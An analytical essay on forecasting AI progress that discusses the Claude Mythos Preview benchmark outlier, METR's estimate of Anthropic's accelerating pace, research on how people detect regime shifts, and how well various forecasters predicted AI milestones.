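AISI could not measure the size of the lead well. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap on how much text it could process per task. Without that cap, AISI could not have calculated a horizon.

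The trend before Mythos Preview was fairly stable. Leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also estimated a doubling time from METR's data on software tasks, again at 80% success. Adding Mythos Preview shortened that estimate only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

### Level against slope

An outlier can mean a one-off gain in level, after which progress continues at the old pace, or a change in slope, after which the lead keeps growing. If the old trend is a + bt and something changes at time t₀, later scores follow

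score = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀)

where J is the one-off gain and c is the added slope. One new score cannot determine both J and c, and t₀ is usually unknown too.

Anthropic's estimate of how much its index sped up depends heavily on where the break is placed. With a break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With a break at Opus 4.6, in February, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The increase is larger with the later break because the same gain is spread over less time.

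Suppose Mythos Preview scored 161 and was six months ahead of a trend of 15.5 points a year. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are then:

| Reading of the outlier | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measurement error, old trend continues | 165 |
| One-off gain, then the old pace | 172 |
| New slope of 28.8 points a year | 182 |
| New slope of 67.4 points a year | 210 |

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers an extreme case in which Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 87 hours and time horizons double every month. After seven months, the time horizon would be more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. With the earlier doubling time of three months, it would be about 440 hours. The article treats Mythos Preview as a probable outlier.

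Refitting the whole trend gives a much calmer answer than drawing a line from the previous model. If n models are spaced s months apart, and the last is E months ahead of the line through the others, adding it to the fit multiplies the slope by

1 + 6E / (n(n + 1)s)

Suppose ten models are released two months apart, with the first nine on trend and the tenth seven months ahead of it. Refitting the trend line to all ten raises its slope by 19%. A line from the ninth model to the tenth shows nine months of progress in two, which is 4.5 times the old pace. The refit is slow to reflect a real break, but an error in either score directly changes the growth rate estimated from the two-point line.

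### Five explanations and their predictions

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written by Benjamin Todd in the spring of 2026, covers five possible explanations for the jump, listed below. They imply different things about the next releases.

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Better tests shrink the lead, and the next models return to the old trend |
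| Anthropic catching up | Anthropic speeds up until it reaches the leaders, but the industry's record does not |
| An unusually large training run | Models of that size keep a fixed lead, while smaller ones return to the old trend |
| A lasting faster trend, as models learn general skills for long tasks | The lead keeps growing, mainly on long tasks |
| AI speeding up research | The lead keeps growing after a delay, and other companies with similar AI speed up too |

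Todd thought the most plausible explanations were noise, catching up and a large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was much larger. A company can bring progress forward by spending more on one training run, but it cannot keep increasing its spending that fast.

The case for AI speeding up research rested partly on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make the AI as valuable to the company as having every employee work four times as fast, and calls a gain that large very unlikely. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times because research also needs computing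 power. Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup in overall progress was less than two times.

Anthropic also said that human research, not AI assistance, had produced the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the people responsible but would not publish the details.

Todd listed in advance the results that would help decide the question, including Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, whether the next one or two big models were above trend on the ECI, whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate, and whether computing power kept getting more expensive.

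### What the next models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on Anthropic's old trend. This is only limited evidence against a faster slope, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model and nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it. However, Anthropic had probably been using Mythos internally for longer.

The next two models to set records on the public ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored roughly 1.6 and 0.6 points above the trend, where the usual scatter is about 1.2 points. No later model set a record before the data ended in mid-August. Todd's ECI test therefore gave no sign that the industry as a whole had sped up.

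Anthropic's own progress sped up. Its best public models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. From then until Fable 5 they gained 22.4 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5. Over the next ten months, Anthropic gained 18 points while the industry record rose 12.5. Anthropic's gain was larger because it included closing that gap.

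In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's new pace should hold steady and OpenAI should not speed up a second time. If AI is instead accelerating research, both companies should keep getting faster.

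### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's November report concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

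| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The range across analysis choices is wider than the statistical interval, and its lower end is close to no acceleration.

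METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, which helped it distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The later internal models do not fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

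A result far above the trend could reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a step at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. A forecaster who leaves out the step will attribute some of its height to the slope and expect too much from later models. But dprkay doubts that the timing fits, because better models should take months to affect the training of their successors. The chart alone does not show how much of the gain comes from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

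METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may be misleading instead.

The public index gives an even lower figure. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, and by 18.2 a year from then to Fable 5, or 1.2 times as fast. Including the two months after Fable 5, which brought no new record, lowers the second rate to 14.3, so there is no acceleration. The index contains no unreleased models, so it would not show a speed-up that had so far appeared only inside Anthropic. We would also expect these results if Anthropic had mostly been catching up. The industry record can therefore stay nearly straight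 while one company moves almost twice as fast as before, at least until that company has been in the lead for a while.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. If the true pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% share implies that AI multiplies it by about 1.3, close to the 1.2 that Todd derived from Greenblatt's estimate in the spring.

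METR's guess of 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the guess does not conflict with Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains in Mythos Preview. AI may have contributed little to the outlier and much more to the models that followed. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This makes ever-larger training runs a less likely explanation for the new slope, though a single large run could still have contributed to the jump.

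Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which the company said could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, which dprkay quotes from the report, is a non-AI factor whose name is redacted. A forecaster can reasonably give METR's judgment more weight than an outsider's guess, but should not treat it like a measurement that others have reproduced.

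Anthropic's own statements were close to the same figure. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With uncertainty this wide, an estimate just under two is hardly different from one just over it, although Anthropic has a safety threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

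Data from OpenAI, whose AI is not far behind Anthropic's, offer a partial test of METR's conclusion. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that they count against it. Researchers' use of AI coding tools at OpenAI has risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. The objection is fair but not decisive, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and AI could still help researchers choose better ones.

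METR also found that OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, sped up around March 2026. That could be the second acceleration that nostalgebraist's account rules out. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not involve AI: after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, OpenAI solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and began using computing power it had not been able to exploit. A series of one-off gains like these looks the same as a lasting acceleration until the gains run out.

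### A rule for outliers

A forecaster who meets the next outlier can proceed as follows:

1. Check the measurement. Find out which version of the model was tested, whether the tests were saturated, and whether the date and the comparison models match those behind the trend.
2. Allow for having noticed the model because it stood out. Among 20 models on an unchanged trend, there is a 37% chance that at least one lands two standard deviations above it.
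3. Split the rest of the lead into a one-off gain and a change in slope, and give weights to error, gain and slope.
4. Forecast under each possibility separately.
5. Write down which future results would shift the weights, and by how much, before those results arrive.

The first step matters most for errors that affect only the newest models. An error confined to the longest tasks can create an outlier, while an error shared by all the models moves the whole trend with them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in human task times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

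AI Impacts' history of technological jumps is of little use for setting the starting weights, because it counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress. Suppose a model lands seven months ahead of the trend, and the forecaster gives 30% to measurement error, 50% to a one-off gain and 20% to a doubled slope. A year later, the best models should be 0, 7 or 19 months ahead of the old trend, respectively. The weighted average is about seven months, the same as for a one-off gain, so a forecast that reports only the average leaves out the 20% chance of a 19-month lead.

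Now suppose that scores scatter around any trend with a standard deviation of three months, and that the forecaster takes seven months as the size of the gain. Six months after the outlier, a comparable model should be 0, 7 or 13 months ahead. The weights then depend on where it lands:

| Next comparable model | Error | One-off gain | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 81% | 19% | 0% |
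| 7 months ahead | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| 10 months ahead | 0% | 71% | 28% |
| 13 months ahead | 0% | 25% | 75% |

A model released after only three months would provide much weaker evidence. The predictions for a one-off gain and a doubled slope would be 7 and 10 months, so even a result of exactly 10 months would multiply the odds of a doubled slope by less than 1.7. The next model also has to be comparable. Using Opus 4.7 to judge Mythos Preview would have shifted most of the probability to measurement error, when Opus 4.7 more likely scored lower because it was a smaller model.

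For Anthropic, the most useful test to set in advance is how fast it improves now that it has caught up. If catching up explains most of the 1.9-fold speed-up, its gains should slow towards the industry's 14 points a year. If they stay near twice its old pace while it leads, the public record must rise faster too. A speed-up at OpenAI that continues after it has used up its backlog of research would strengthen the case that AI is the cause.

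## How forecasters respond to change

A forecaster can calculate how far a surprising result should move a forecast, but most people rely on intuition. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe one company that overreacted to signs of change and another that underreacted. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in an X-ray manufacturing method and moved substantial resources into it, but the expected shift in the industry never came. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. Such examples are easy to pick with hindsight, so Massey and Wu ran experiments in which they could calculate the right answer.

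### Guessing when an urn has changed

In these experiments, a computer draws coloured balls one at a time. It starts with an urn of mostly red balls, and before every draw there is a fixed chance q that it switches permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants know q and the mix of balls in both urns, but they have to work out from the colours drawn whether the switch has happened.

The optimal answer comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that the switch has already happened, it rises to p + (1 − p)q before the next draw. A blue ball then multiplies the odds of a switch by d, and a red ball divides them by d. The value of d is 1.5 if the urns are 60% and 40% red, and 9 if they are 90% and 10% red. When the first few balls are all blue, the probability of a switch should be:

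| Blue balls so far | Stable and noisy (q = 2%, d = 1.5) | Unstable and clear (q = 20%, d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 69% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 99.7% |

People allow for this difference, but not enough. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. On average, they did so when that probability was 11% in the most stable and noisy condition, and 90% in the most unstable and clear condition. Some of the delay in the clear condition was unavoidable, because a single blue ball there can raise the probability from about 20% to about 70%. Overall, the students changed their predictions 42% more often than the optimal rule would have, and they were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the optimal rule.

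Another experiment paired different urns with different draws so that the right answer stayed the same. Three red balls and then three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch if d is 1.5 and q is 5%. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost the same chance if d is 4 and q is 15%. Participants tended to overestimate the chance of a switch in the stable, noisy conditions and underestimate it in the unstable, clear ones.

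Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal and give too little weight to how reliable the system's signals are and how often the system changes. The idea extends work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people judge small samples. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five flips look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the five flips favour the 70% coin by only 13 to 1, while the 60 flips favour it by 30 to 1.

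The hypothesis predicts where people will react more strongly relative to the optimum, not whether they will overreact overall. When 40 participants gave a probability after every ball, they adjusted their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. After a blue ball in the most unstable and clear condition, they typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points when the correct increase was 23. In the most stable and noisy condition, they raised it by 2 when the correct increase was 6. The second shortfall is smaller in points but at least as large in proportion, so this comparison is weaker evidence for system neglect than the other two experiments.

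Practice helps only somewhat. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, gave participants 20 trials in a single system. Average performance improved, but the neglect did not disappear, and in some of the 12 systems people learned almost nothing. Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, replicated the original pattern in 30 people whose brains they scanned during the task.

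The journal's reviewers noted that other habits could produce the same results. For instance, participants might pull the stated values of q and d towards the average of those they had met during the experiment. That is a mistake when the true values are known, but forecasters outside the laboratory are never told them, and pulling an uncertain estimate towards a typical value is the recommended approach under credibility weighting. The experiments therefore show that people use known values badly, but they don't quite show that real forecasters are wrong to be cautious.

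### The difficulty of beating simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested forecasters on real events since the 1980s. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall that experts in his early studies had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The paper also scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small, and the researchers chose subjects that change slowly.

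A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

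These rules suited the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Most questions about the world are like that, so a base rate is usually a good place to start. But a good record on such questions is weak evidence of how well someone will forecast when a trend speeds up.

### Forecasts of AI progress

On the tournament's four resolved questions about AI achievements, the superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress. Three questions concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts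 8.6%.

A different group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, roughly a year ahead:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
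| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their worst error was on revenue, which grew about 4.8 times. Many of those who explained their reasoning had extrapolated from past growth of two or three times a year. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest of the group.

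The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This may not represent five years of expected progress, because, as a reader pointed out, the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

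In April 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

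These medians imply that horizons would double every 210 to 255 days. That is slower even than METR's long-run trend since 2019, in which the 50% horizon doubles every 196 days. The typical panellist therefore forecast a slowdown from both the old pace and the new one, rather than a pace between them.

Panellists have revised some of their longer-term views. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'.

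### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rough rule is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

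Revenue and mathematics are the clearest examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

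Todd's other forecasts were mostly bolder than the panel's, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But his forecast that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may have been too high.

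He gives two main reasons why some of his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a move from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to a move from 10% to 12%.

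### Wrong weights and wrong scales

These two errors need different remedies, and a hypothetical benchmark can illustrate how to tell them apart. Suppose the best score was 3% a year ago and is 20% now. If capability rises steadily, the log odds of solving a problem should rise by about the same amount each year, as in the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose also that the older trend was half as fast.

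| Method | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|
| Recent pace, in log-odds | 67% |
| Halfway between the two paces, in log-odds | 55% |
| Old pace, in log-odds | 42% |
| Last year's gain of 17 points, added again | 37% |

If the recent pace continues, splitting the difference misses by 12 points. Adding last year's gain in percentage points misses by 30, which is worse than ignoring the acceleration. Changing the weights would not correct this, because the forecaster already gives full weight to the right year but measures its progress on the wrong scale.

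A forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends may have been reasonable. If a forecaster gives each trend an even chance, the halfway forecast will predict too little change whenever the faster trend continues, and one such outcome does not show that the weights were bad. A forecast that kept both possibilities, with a range whose upper end included the faster trend, would be better.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast probably suffered from both errors. The score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. At half that pace in log-odds, it would still have reached about 76%, more than twice his forecast for the end of the year. This suggests the scale mattered a lot, although he made the forecast in August 2025, before the score had reached 40%.

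A benchmark can also be the wrong measure for the question, as Naam's comparison with real work suggests. Someone could forecast benchmark results perfectly and still overestimate how well AI will do real work.

### Cotra's revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Her median was close to the 26 hours that METR's trend since 2023 implied at the time. But the trend since 2024 implied 62 hours, so she gave that trend less than a one-in-five chance of continuing. METR later re-estimated the trend since 2024 as even faster.

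Seven weeks later, she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. The main new evidence was Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Her original forecast of 24 hours implied a horizon of six to seven hours for a model released in early February. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was below that, so the measurement alone did not contradict her old forecast.

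Cotra quadrupled her forecast after one noisy measurement, which resembles the overreaction in the urn experiments, but she did not take the measured 12 hours literally. She relied more on the long tasks the model had completed, and on AI agents that had built large, well-specified programs that would take people weeks or months. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling time of about 107 days, which is between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. In effect, she had moved most of her weight to an existing trend. METR's existing tasks are too short to show whether the forecast of 24 hours or 100 hours was closer.

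### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has made forecasting errors in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%.

Some measures were much further behind than others. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months late, while its annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph the group had published, which contained an error. Averaging individual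 predictions instead of categories of predictions raises the overall figure from 65% to 75%.

The group then revised its forecasts towards faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group had become unsure which time horizon such a system would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but the forecasts barely changed.

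In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in November from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this under a 4% chance of happening by November. They calculate that a speedup of this size puts AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

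The 1.7 figure is inferred from a wide estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, then METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace implies that AI multiplies progress by 1.2 to 2.1. The lower figure would have surprised almost no one in the group. AI would also account for less of the acceleration if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, that Anthropic got the benefits of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

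The model was therefore probably too confident, but how badly it failed depends on a number that nobody has measured well. AI 2027 mostly predicted faster progress on specific figures for 2025 than occurred, while the August model apparently underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research a year later. Correcting for the first error would have made the second one worse.

### What one period can show

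Most of these forecasts fell short for the same reason, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one. But the same advances in AI lifted all four scores. If the results moved together completely, the ratio would be about what any one result gives, which is between two and four to one.

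In the same tournament, expecting more change would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, which moved slowly. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

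Forecasters who expected little change also did well on some questions about AI. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says it has not. In the survey for 2025, a forecaster who assumed that public concern would stay at its starting level of about 0.4% would have beaten the median forecast of 2%.

AI revenue can grow fast while GDP changes little because the revenue started so small. Even $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output. A forecaster can therefore be right to expect no visible effect for several years while revenue multiplies, but that forecast becomes less reliable with each doubling.

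Forecasters who disagree can settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Success on the day-long tasks of an existing benchmark would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected it. The sample was too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but most of the gap between the groups seems to have come from disagreement about whether AI would manage such month-long projects, which a test can show.
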